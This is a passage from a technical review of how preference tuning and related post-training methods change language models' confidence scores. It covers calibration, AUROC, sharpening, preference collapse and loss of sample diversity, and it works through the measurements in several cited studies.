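| Always retrieve | 100% | 17.77 | 100% | 19.75 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed how often the original model retrieved, because few of its confidence scores fell between those values. Xie and colleagues sorted the model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence was 0.001 or less in the lowest two groups and 1.000, to three decimals, in the top six.

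Rescaling would fix this. Accuracy rose from 45% in the lowest of those six groups to 94% in the highest, so the order of the scores near 1 was still informative. An engineer could therefore obtain any retrieval rate if the scores were saved with enough digits.

Rescaling the original model's confidence would not improve how it ranks answers. Its AUROC on these questions was 0.829, compared with 0.908 for the fine-tuned copy, so at the same retrieval rate the original model would retrieve more often for answers that were already right.

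Xie and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model retrieves more efficiently, gaining 0.43 points of accuracy for each percentage point of retrieval, compared with 0.36 for the original. This comparison overstates the benefit of better ranking, because the fine-tuned model also had more to gain from retrieval. At the two most similar retrieval rates, the fine-tuned model gained 8.31 points (retrieving 19.4% of the time) and the original gained 7.86 points (21.5%). These gains are 42% and 44%, respectively, of what each model gained from always retrieving.

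The accuracy of the ten groups lets us compare the two models at equal retrieval rates, whatever the scale of their scores. Retrieving for the least confident 20% of questions would cover 36% of the original model's wrong answers and 39% of the fine-tuned model's. Retrieving for 60% would cover 87% of the original model's wrong answers and 93% of the fine-tuned model's. Rescaling the threshold would let the original model reach that 60% rate, but retrieval would still miss 13% of its wrong answers, about twice the fine-tuned model's 7%.

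## How preference tuning can distort confidence

In the retrieval experiment, most confidence scores from the original Qwen3 model were very close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, the last stage of that model's training. The standard objective of preference tuning shows how this could happen and helps distinguish damage to the scale of the scores from damage to their order.

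### The optimum and its log-odds

Preference tuning starts from a reference model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. For each question, it looks for answer probabilities π(y) that maximise

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and the second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible probabilities are

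π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes them add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is constant and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is designed to reach the same optimum.

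For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

ln(π*(a) / π*(b)) = ln(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

Tuning therefore shifts the log-odds between two answers by their reward difference divided by β. If β is 0.1 and two equally likely answers differ in reward by 0.3, the shift is 3 and the odds become 95 to 5. With a reward difference of 0.6, the odds become 99.75 to 0.25. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, while answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio.

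A large shift can be justified. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose a judge picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time. A verdict for answer a should multiply the odds on a by 7/3, a shift of 0.85 in log odds. With a reward difference of 0.85, β = 1 produces this shift. With β = 0.1 the shift is 8.5, which would be justified only if ten independent judges of the same quality had all chosen a. The objective does not tie β to the judges' reliability, so the tuned model can end up far more certain than the evidence allows.

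### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a tuned model can exaggerate the balance of people's preferences even if the reward model represents them perfectly. If 70% of people prefer answer a to answer b, and the reference model favours a by 80 to 20, then at β = 1 the two odds multiply (7/3 × 4 = 9.3) and the tuned model favours a by 90 to 10. Without any penalty, the optimal model always chooses the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%.

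Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards the minority view. If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, a moderate reward cannot make that answer likely. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference probabilities within a pair were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because a longer response's probability is the product of more token probabilities.

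In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to multiple-choice questions. They argue that a model tuned to strongly favour one response over another learns to do this in general, and so strongly favours one option whether or not it is right. This is plausible, but the formula alone doesn't establish it. A lopsided reference model explains why the tuned model is lopsided, but doesn't explain why tuning makes it more so. The extra confidence has to come from the reward, a small β, or the way training fits the data. Matching people's preferences would not guarantee calibration either, since an answer that 70% of people prefer may have any chance of being right.

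### Sharpening and typicality bias

People may prefer an answer partly because it reads like text they have seen before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology, such as people's liking for things they have met often. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. The optimum becomes

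π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

If two answers have equal merit, tuning multiplies the log-odds between them by 1 + α/β. When α and β are both 0.1, the factor is 2, and a probability split of 80 to 20 becomes 94 to 6.

A temperature of 1 + α/β, applied to the probabilities of whole answers, undoes the sharpening exactly. If the answers differ in merit, it leaves

π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y) / (α + β))

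which is the optimum for raters without the bias and a penalty of α + β instead of β. When a confidence score rests on two options of equal merit, such as "True" and "False", sharpening does not change the order of the questions at all. With more options it can, for the same reason that temperature scaling can.

The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

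Of two equally correct responses, the more typical one might also be clearer or better organised, and part of the estimated α would then reflect a reward for real quality. The estimates also use the log-likelihood per token, while the formula requires the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, a weight of 0.57 on it equals a weight of 0.57/n on the whole log-likelihood of an n-token answer. With β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for a 100-token answer. A single temperature would therefore overcorrect long answers and undercorrect short ones.

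Language models used as judges show similar preferences. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a preference for responses that state commonly known facts over responses that fit the instruction more precisely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing as a judge. A tuned model's judgements may therefore carry the bias without strengthening it from one generation to the next.

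### A constant shift and confident reward models

Suppose the reward favours "True" over "False" by the same amount on every question, and tuning raises the log-odds of "True" by 2 each time. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.65, 0.88 and 0.99. The order stays the same, and Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift of −2 restores the old scores exactly. Temperature scaling cannot, because 0.65 stays above 0.5 at every temperature and so can never return to 0.2.

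Reward models may cause this kind of shift in stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses, one labelled better and one worse, and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. They then gave reward models the same response twice, once with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and once with one from 0 to 3.

| Reward model | Response | Higher reward with high confidence | Higher reward with low confidence |
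|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | better | 2,884 | 89 |
| ArmoRM | worse | 2,598 | 374 |
| Tulu-2-DPO | better | 1,780 | 1,205 |
| Tulu-2-DPO | worse | 1,755 | 1,222 |

ArmoRM scored responses higher with high stated confidence than with low for 97% of the better responses and 87% of the worse ones, so response quality made only a modest difference. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model tuned with DPO that can also score responses, did so much less often, for about 60% of each kind. Another test paired the better response with low confidence and the worse one with high confidence. ArmoRM then scored the worse response higher in 1,754 of 2,952 pairs, compared with 231 of 2,968 when no confidence was stated.

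Training against such a reward would raise the odds of high numbers over low ones on every question. This shift alone preserves the order of the underlying probabilities, but a user who sees only the stated number loses most of that ordering. Suppose a model states its confidence as either "high" or "low", and says "high" for 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.70. If the log-odds of "high" rise by 4 for every answer, the shares become 99% and 96%, and AUROC falls to 0.52. Software that records the probability of the word "high" could still use it to separate right answers from wrong ones.

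The tests show more about which responses reward models score highly than about how the tuned models became overconfident. Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training data generally lack stated confidence scores, so ArmoRM probably rewards high stated confidence as a by-product of something else, perhaps of rewarding assured prose. The ordinary tuning prompts in their main experiment didn't ask for a confidence score either. Rewarding high stated confidence has no effect if the model never states any, so the overconfidence in that case must have come from rewards for other features of the responses.

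### Rewards for tone and length

Some rewards vary between questions in ways unrelated to correctness. Suppose a reward model gives 0.02 points per extra word and β is 0.1. An answer ten words longer than its rival then gains 2 in log-odds. If the longer answer is right on some questions and wrong on others, this shift raises confidence in both right and wrong answers, by amounts that differ between questions. It affects the ranking as random noise would.

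No function of the confidence score alone can remove this noise, because an answer that was likely from the start can have the same score as one that gained only from its length. A method to remove it would also need the answers' lengths as input. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* lists several studies that found such biases in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position in the prompt, and for the judge's own writing.

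### Collapse and ties

Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it happens even if the reward is perfect. The collapse removes all the information about uncertainty that the reference model's probabilities contained, and no later adjustment of the scores can recover it.

With a penalty and finite rewards, the formula never produces a probability of exactly 1. Ties in confidence then come from rounding, from a small set of stated confidence levels, or from taking too few samples. Sharpening causes more ties of the last kind, because ten samples agree more often when the most likely answer's probability is closer to 1.

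Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured ties of this kind on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten samples from a tuned model fell into one group. Self-consistency on those questions is 1.0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC among them must be 0.5. Uncertainty in the token probabilities still gave a weak signal. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 reduced the share of questions with a single group only from 62% to 38%. The share also depends heavily on the grouping method, and grouping by similarity of meaning gave 79% rather than 40%.

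Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Liu compared training stages in two model families. In Zephyr, which is built on Mistral, the share of questions with a single group rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In Tulu 3, which is built on Llama, the share was 0.5% after DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The largest jump, from 1.0% to 28.5%, was between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, which differ by more than one training stage.

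Other work also finds that diversity collapse depends on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages. The line trained to reason at length lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while the line trained to follow instructions lost it in DPO. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' output can even be more varied than the text they should imitate.

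### A Gaussian illustration

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its confidence scores, written as log-odds, follow a normal distribution with mean 0.6 for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. For normal distributions,

AUROC = Φ(difference between the means / √(variance for right answers + variance for wrong answers))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here that is Φ(1.2 / √2) = 0.80. The table shows what each distortion does, along with the slope of the Platt scaling that would restore calibration. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism and do not describe any real model.

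| Change to the log-odds | AUROC | Platt slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| All tripled | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 2 added to all | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 2 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| All positive values tied | 0.76 | – |

Platt scaling can calibrate the noisy scores, but only by pulling them towards 0.5. About two thirds of the calibrated scores lie between 0.20 and 0.80 without noise, and between 0.36 and 0.64 with noise of standard deviation 2.

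Sharpening can reduce the effect of noise on the ranking. Suppose rewards for tone add a random difference with a standard deviation of 0.2, and β is 0.1. The noise in the log-odds then has a standard deviation of 2, and AUROC is 0.65. If raters also have a typicality bias with α = 0.1, the original log-odds double while the noise stays the same, and AUROC is 0.73. In general, the noise relative to the original signal is the standard deviation of the reward difference divided by α + β.

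Rewards can also carry information about correctness. If tuning adds noise of standard deviation 1 but also moves right and wrong answers 0.5 further apart, AUROC stays at about 0.80. If it moves them even further apart, the ranking improves. The objective therefore does not imply that preference tuning damages discrimination, because the effect depends on how well the reward tracks correctness on the questions being asked.

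### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the choice of target from the failure to reach it, and the formula describes only the target. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference.

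Early stopping can have much the same effect as the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. In idealised training without a penalty, the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly with time. In the simplest model of this, each answer's log-probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, so after time t the log-odds between a and b have shifted by t × (r(a) − r(b)). This is the earlier formula with t in place of 1/β, so in this model the four distortions also appear when training stops early, but more mildly.

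DPO can overshoot the target. If seven of ten raters prefer a to b and β = 0.1, its loss is lowest when the log-odds have shifted by ln(7/3) / 0.1 = 8.5. If a single rater compared the two answers, the loss keeps falling as the shift grows, and only early stopping or the network's limits keep the shift from growing further. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that DPO rewards a wider gap between the two answers relative to the reference model, whatever their actual probabilities. Their argument explains overconfidence but not what happens to the ranking.

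The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. A test question is usually absent from the tuning data, so its log-odds change only through what the model learned from other examples. These changes may be smaller or larger than the reward model's scores for that question would imply.

Reversing sharpening exactly requires applying a temperature to whole answers, but language models apply temperature token by token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that token-level temperature rescales the probabilities at every step by an amount that depends on the text so far, whereas raising the whole answer's probability to a power requires rescaling by only one overall constant. Karan and Du (2025) note in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a power above 1 on whole answers favours opening tokens with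 a few very likely continuations, whereas a low token-level temperature favours tokens with many less likely ones.

In the earlier example of "Boston", "New York" and "New Haven", suppose tuning squares the probabilities of the whole answers and an engineer tries to reverse this with a temperature of 2.

| Answer | Reference model | After tuning | Temperature 2, token by token | Temperature 2, whole answers |
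|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| New York | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| New Haven | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Token-level temperature restores the ratio of "New York" to "New Haven" because they differ only in their last token. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two kinds of temperature always agree on the last token. But token-level temperature moves "Boston" further from its original probability. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that getting the first token right requires knowing how the probability spreads over everything that could follow. The result is therefore exact for one-token answers, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test, and only approximate for longer text.

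Finally, tuning changes which answers the model gives. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.62 and the wrong answer 0.38, so the log-odds of the right answer are 0.5. If a reward for length lowers the log-odds by 1.5, to −1.0, the tuned model gives the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.73. The Gaussian example leaves out this effect because its right and wrong answers stay the same. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, further training with DPO raised average accuracy over seven tasks from 78.2% to 81.3%, so at least 3% of the answers must have changed. Unless both models score the same fixed set of answers, a change in AUROC can therefore reflect new answers as well as a new ranking, as in Lamb and colleagues' temperature experiment.

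## What measurements of tuned models show

In theory, preference tuning can damage both the scale and the order of a model's confidence scores, so only measurements can show how much it damages each. Most published measurements cover only the scale, and those that cover the order rarely include the base model.

### Early measurements of scale

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test in 2022, as a short side experiment in a study of base models. Their largest base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The versions tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three question sets. With two answer options, this lowers a confidence of 0.97 to 0.80.

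The same temperature worked on all three sets, as one would expect if tuning had mostly multiplied the log-odds by a constant. Kadavath and colleagues also mention earlier results on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

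The 2023 GPT-4 report also compared calibration before and after RLHF. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, it showed that tuning made calibration worse.

Neither comparison shows what happened to the ranking. The curves that Kadavath and colleagues plot include the probability of every option, even those the model did not choose, so they cannot show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The success of a single temperature doesn't show whether the ranking got worse either, because in the Gaussian illustration Platt scaling could calibrate even the noisiest scores, although their AUROC had fallen from 0.80 to 0.65.

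### Accuracy and ranking across chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured calibration and discrimination in 14 chat models. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions, each with two phrasings of the prompt, or about 600,000 prompts in total. The confidence score was the probability of the token that gave the answer's letter. The table shows six of the models. Its last two columns give points per 100 questions when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2.

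| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Answering everything | Abstaining below a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Across all 14, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with calibration error, though the second correlation is not statistically significant. Plaut and colleagues conclude that more capable models' confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones but is no better calibrated. The claim about separation is well supported, but the one about calibration is less certain because, with only 14 models, the result is compatible with a true correlation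 anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36.

The abstention test used 20 labelled questions to choose each model's threshold. This worked almost as well as using half of all the questions, while using 10 worked much less well. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly the same accuracy, but the threshold raised SOLAR's score by 8 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 25, in line with their AUROCs. Five of the 14 models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the better models gained little. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, went from 73.3 to 73.6.

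These AUROCs also depend on how the score is defined. Plaut and colleagues found that using the largest logit instead of the probability usually lowered AUROC, but for SOLAR it raised it from 0.599 to 0.652. They also calculated probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Xie and colleagues found that counting only the probability of the valid options raised the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 0.457 to 0.788 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but made almost no difference for GLM-4, another open model.

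Plaut and colleagues combine their results with those of Kadavath and colleagues to conclude that tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it. An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that some information survives. Plaut and colleagues tested no base models, however, so their results don't show how much was lost. GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC of 0.855 could be lower or higher than its base model's. Falcon 7B's AUROC of 0.518 isn't clear evidence of erasure, because the model's accuracy was close to chance and it may never have had much information to lose.

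### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its own tuned version controls for size and pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) made this comparison for six models. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, ECE by 13.1 points and the Brier score by 6.5 points.

Some of the overconfidence came from formatting. Chat models normally receive their input in a template, a set of markers that divides the conversation into turns. Adding the template to the tuned models, without changing their weights, raised ECE by another 2.7 points, about a sixth of the total increase. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report a related finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

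The increase in ECE isn't universal. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The models sorted 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 types, such as setting an alarm. The tuned version had a higher ECE in five pairs and a lower one in these three:

| Model | ECE of base version | ECE of tuned version |
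|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |

These three base models were poorly calibrated, so tuning had room to improve their calibration. The confidence score was the probability of the whole generated text, which depends on the text's length. Ganesh and colleagues call this score an approximation. They also point out that a model can have a low ECE if it is inaccurate and unconfident. They did not test abstention.

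Base models are also calibrated only under some conditions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence over the meanings of sampled answers in base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. When they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions, they became underconfident. Tuned models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first. Anyone comparing a base model that answers immediately with a tuned model that reasons first would therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of tuning.

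*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 the same questions in several wordings. Wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. If wording changes a model's confidence without changing its chance of being right, it adds noise to the ranking. This is a reason to suspect that tuning harmed discrimination, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured sensitivity to wording, not AUROC.

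The Brier scores from the six pairs increased (worsened), but this result is inconclusive because recalibration might remove some or all of the increase.

### Effects of further tuning on the ranking

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy, AUROC and ECE before and after tuning. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model in the retrieval experiment, with GRPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning for 1,600 steps each. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

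| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Xie and colleagues found that, on average, DPO lowered AUROC and GRPO left it almost unchanged, with gains on four tasks and losses on three. Both methods lowered ECE. These averages support the paper's summary, that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, only for the ranking after DPO.

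As Xie and colleagues note, much of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. When nearly every score is close to 1, ECE is close to the error rate. On BoolQ, DPO cut the error rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, and ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.105. On TriviaQA, however, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 after DPO even though accuracy fell by a point. The scores still jumped from near 0 to near 1, but the jump now came closer to the point where accuracy passes 50%.

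The fall in AUROC after DPO came almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks hardly changed, although AUROC rose by 0.041 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and fell by 0.056 on BoolQ.

On GSM8K, the DPO model lost enough discrimination to matter for abstention. It made fewer mistakes overall than the starting model, about 82 in 1,319 answers against 99. But in the half of the answers with the highest confidence, it made 31 mistakes and the starting model made 14. A system that answered only the half of the questions with the highest confidence would therefore make fewer mistakes with the starting model, even though that model is less accurate overall.

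Part of this loss may come from how Xie and colleagues recorded the scores. On GSM8K, the model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No". They saved only the 20 most likely tokens and assigned all others zero probability. If "No" was missing from the 20, the confidence was exactly 1, and all such answers were tied. Sharpening makes these ties more likely, so the full logits might have shown a better ranking.

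The experiment also says little about preference tuning as developers normally practise it:

- The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so its AUROC of 0.806 includes any damage from that stage.
- The training data came from the same tasks as the test, with 5,000 examples of each, and included practice in judging answers.
- The DPO pairs involved no human preferences. The preferred response was the correct label or one of the model's own correct answers. The rejected response was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia answers, an empty string.

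### Confidence before and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found a much larger change in the ranking. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The first learned by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and the second by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a stronger model. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them.

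Li and colleagues first measured the model's confidence before it had written anything, using a score that rises as the probabilities for the first token become more concentrated. They tested how well this score predicted whether the model's most common sampled answer would be right. They then measured the average confidence over each complete solution, kept the most confident 10% of the solutions to each problem, and took their most common answer. All figures in the table are averages over four sets of competition and test problems.

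| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's early confidence tended to be higher on problems it would fail, with an AUROC below 0.5 on all four problem sets. Two of the sets, from the AIME competition, have only 30 problems each, but on the 500 problems of MATH500 the AUROC was 0.255, too low to be due to chance.

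Li and colleagues interpret this as a weaker ability to judge difficulty. But a consistently inverted score is still informative. Reversing it would give an average AUROC of 0.680, the highest of the four, although order-preserving recalibration cannot do this and the inversion might not hold for new kinds of problem. The score also concerns only the first token, so it may reflect how the model tends to begin a solution more than how likely it is to finish one correctly.

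Once the solutions were complete, the same model's confidence helped select correct answers. Voting among its most confident solutions raised accuracy by 5.4 points, whereas the same filter lowered accuracy for the supervised and distilled versions. On AIME 2024, the reinforcement-learning version's right and wrong solutions had similar confidence at the start, but the two diverged as the reasoning continued. In the distilled version, wrong solutions had higher confidence than right ones towards the end.

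The first measurement compares different problems, as AUROC does elsewhere in this discussion of abstention, while the second compares several solutions to the same problem. A score can pick the best of ten solutions to every problem and still be higher on hard problems than on easy ones, so the voting result does not show that the score can identify which problems to skip.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered AUROC in this experiment but raised it in Xie and colleagues'. The training data may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues included both right and wrong answers, each labelled correctly, while Li and colleagues used only correct solutions, which contain no mistakes for a model to learn to recognise. Knowing which training method was used is therefore not enough to predict whether AUROC will rise or fall. Neither experiment used human preferences, and both began with a model that had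 already been tuned.

### Loss of sample diversity

Liu also tested token entropy on the TruthfulQA questions where all ten samples agreed. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step of a single answer. Its AUROC on these questions was 0.603, against 0.5 for agreement between samples. Over all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599, and a score based on the spread of the sampled answers had 0.548. The token probabilities therefore kept a little information that the samples had lost.

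The loss of diversity varied greatly between models. The table shows the average number of groups among ten sampled answers to each of 200 questions. Ten groups would mean every answer was different.

| Model line | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | – | 3.58 |

In Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did, which is another reason not to blame DPO alone. In Tulu 3, the stages after supervised fine-tuning restored most of the lost diversity. Liu attributes the difference to the recipes, since Zephyr used one preference dataset, while Tulu 3 used several kinds, corrected for a bias towards length, and then added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Qwen3's developers released no intermediate version, so the table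 has a gap there.

The limit on answer length also mattered. In a test of 50 questions with the tuned Qwen model, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 32% when answers were limited to 40 tokens, 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Liu grouped answers by the letter pairs they shared, and longer answers share a smaller proportion of pairs, so part of this fall comes from the grouping method.

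More diversity does not always mean better discrimination. When ten samples from a base model form more than nine groups, the most common answer usually appears only once or twice. Self-consistency is then 0.1 or 0.2 on nearly every question, so most questions are tied at the bottom of the scale instead of the top. Losing some diversity could improve the ranking if the samples then agreed more on questions the model knows. The comparisons between training stages measured diversity and token entropy, but not how well the base model's samples separated right answers from wrong ones.

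### When two models make different mistakes

Measuring AUROC for both the base and the tuned model would still leave a problem, because the two models get different questions right.

One effect makes AUROC rise with accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to some multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest, and its confidence separates the two kinds perfectly. Its lucky guesses have the same confidence as its mistakes, so each pair of a lucky guess and a mistake is a tie. If A is the model's accuracy and L is the share of all questions on which it guesses correctly,

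AUROC = 1 − L / (2A)

On questions with four options, a model that can answer 10% of them and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 33% and an AUROC of 0.65. One that can answer 80% has an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.97. Both models' confidence perfectly separates the questions they can answer from those they guess on, so the difference in AUROC comes only from lucky guesses. This could explain part of the correlation that Plaut and colleagues found.

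Lucky guesses could also explain a result that puzzled Plaut and colleagues. Their models had almost the same average accuracy on WinoGrande (59%) and HellaSwag (58%), but the average AUROC was 0.579 on WinoGrande and 0.678 on HellaSwag. WinoGrande has two options per question and HellaSwag has four, so lucky guesses are more common on WinoGrande. At these accuracies, the formula gives a maximum AUROC of 0.66 for WinoGrande and 0.88 for HellaSwag. Plaut and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick models.

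Higher accuracy can also lower AUROC. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right with a confidence of 0.9, 20 wrong with a confidence of 0.5, and another 20, all trick questions, wrong with a confidence of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.75. Tuning then teaches it the correct answers to the 20 questions it was unsure of, and its confidence in them rises to 0.9. Accuracy rises to 80%, but AUROC falls to 0.5, because the remaining mistakes, all on trick questions, have the same confidence as the correct answers. On the 80 questions that both versions answer the same way, AUROC is 0.5 for both, so tuning has not damaged the ranking of those answers.

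Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge each other's answers as true or false. Models of every size found it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This is direct evidence that discrimination depends on the answers as well as on the model that scores them. A more capable model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

Grading adds another source of error. Liu graded the same answers first by word overlap with a reference answer and then with a language model. The share marked correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, and the AUROC of token entropy rose from 0.571 to 0.599. This 0.028 increase is larger than the average drop after DPO in Xie and colleagues' experiment. If a grader favours the wording of tuned models, a comparison with a base model will be biased.

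### The missing experiment

A direct test would have the base and tuned models score the same answers. Both models would then be judged on the same set of right and wrong answers, so a difference in AUROC could not come from their making different mistakes or from chance differences in the answers they generated.

The test could use a family of models whose developers released every stage, such as Olmo 3, Tulu 3 or Zephyr. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure would be:

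1. Collect one set of answers from the base model and another from the tuned model.
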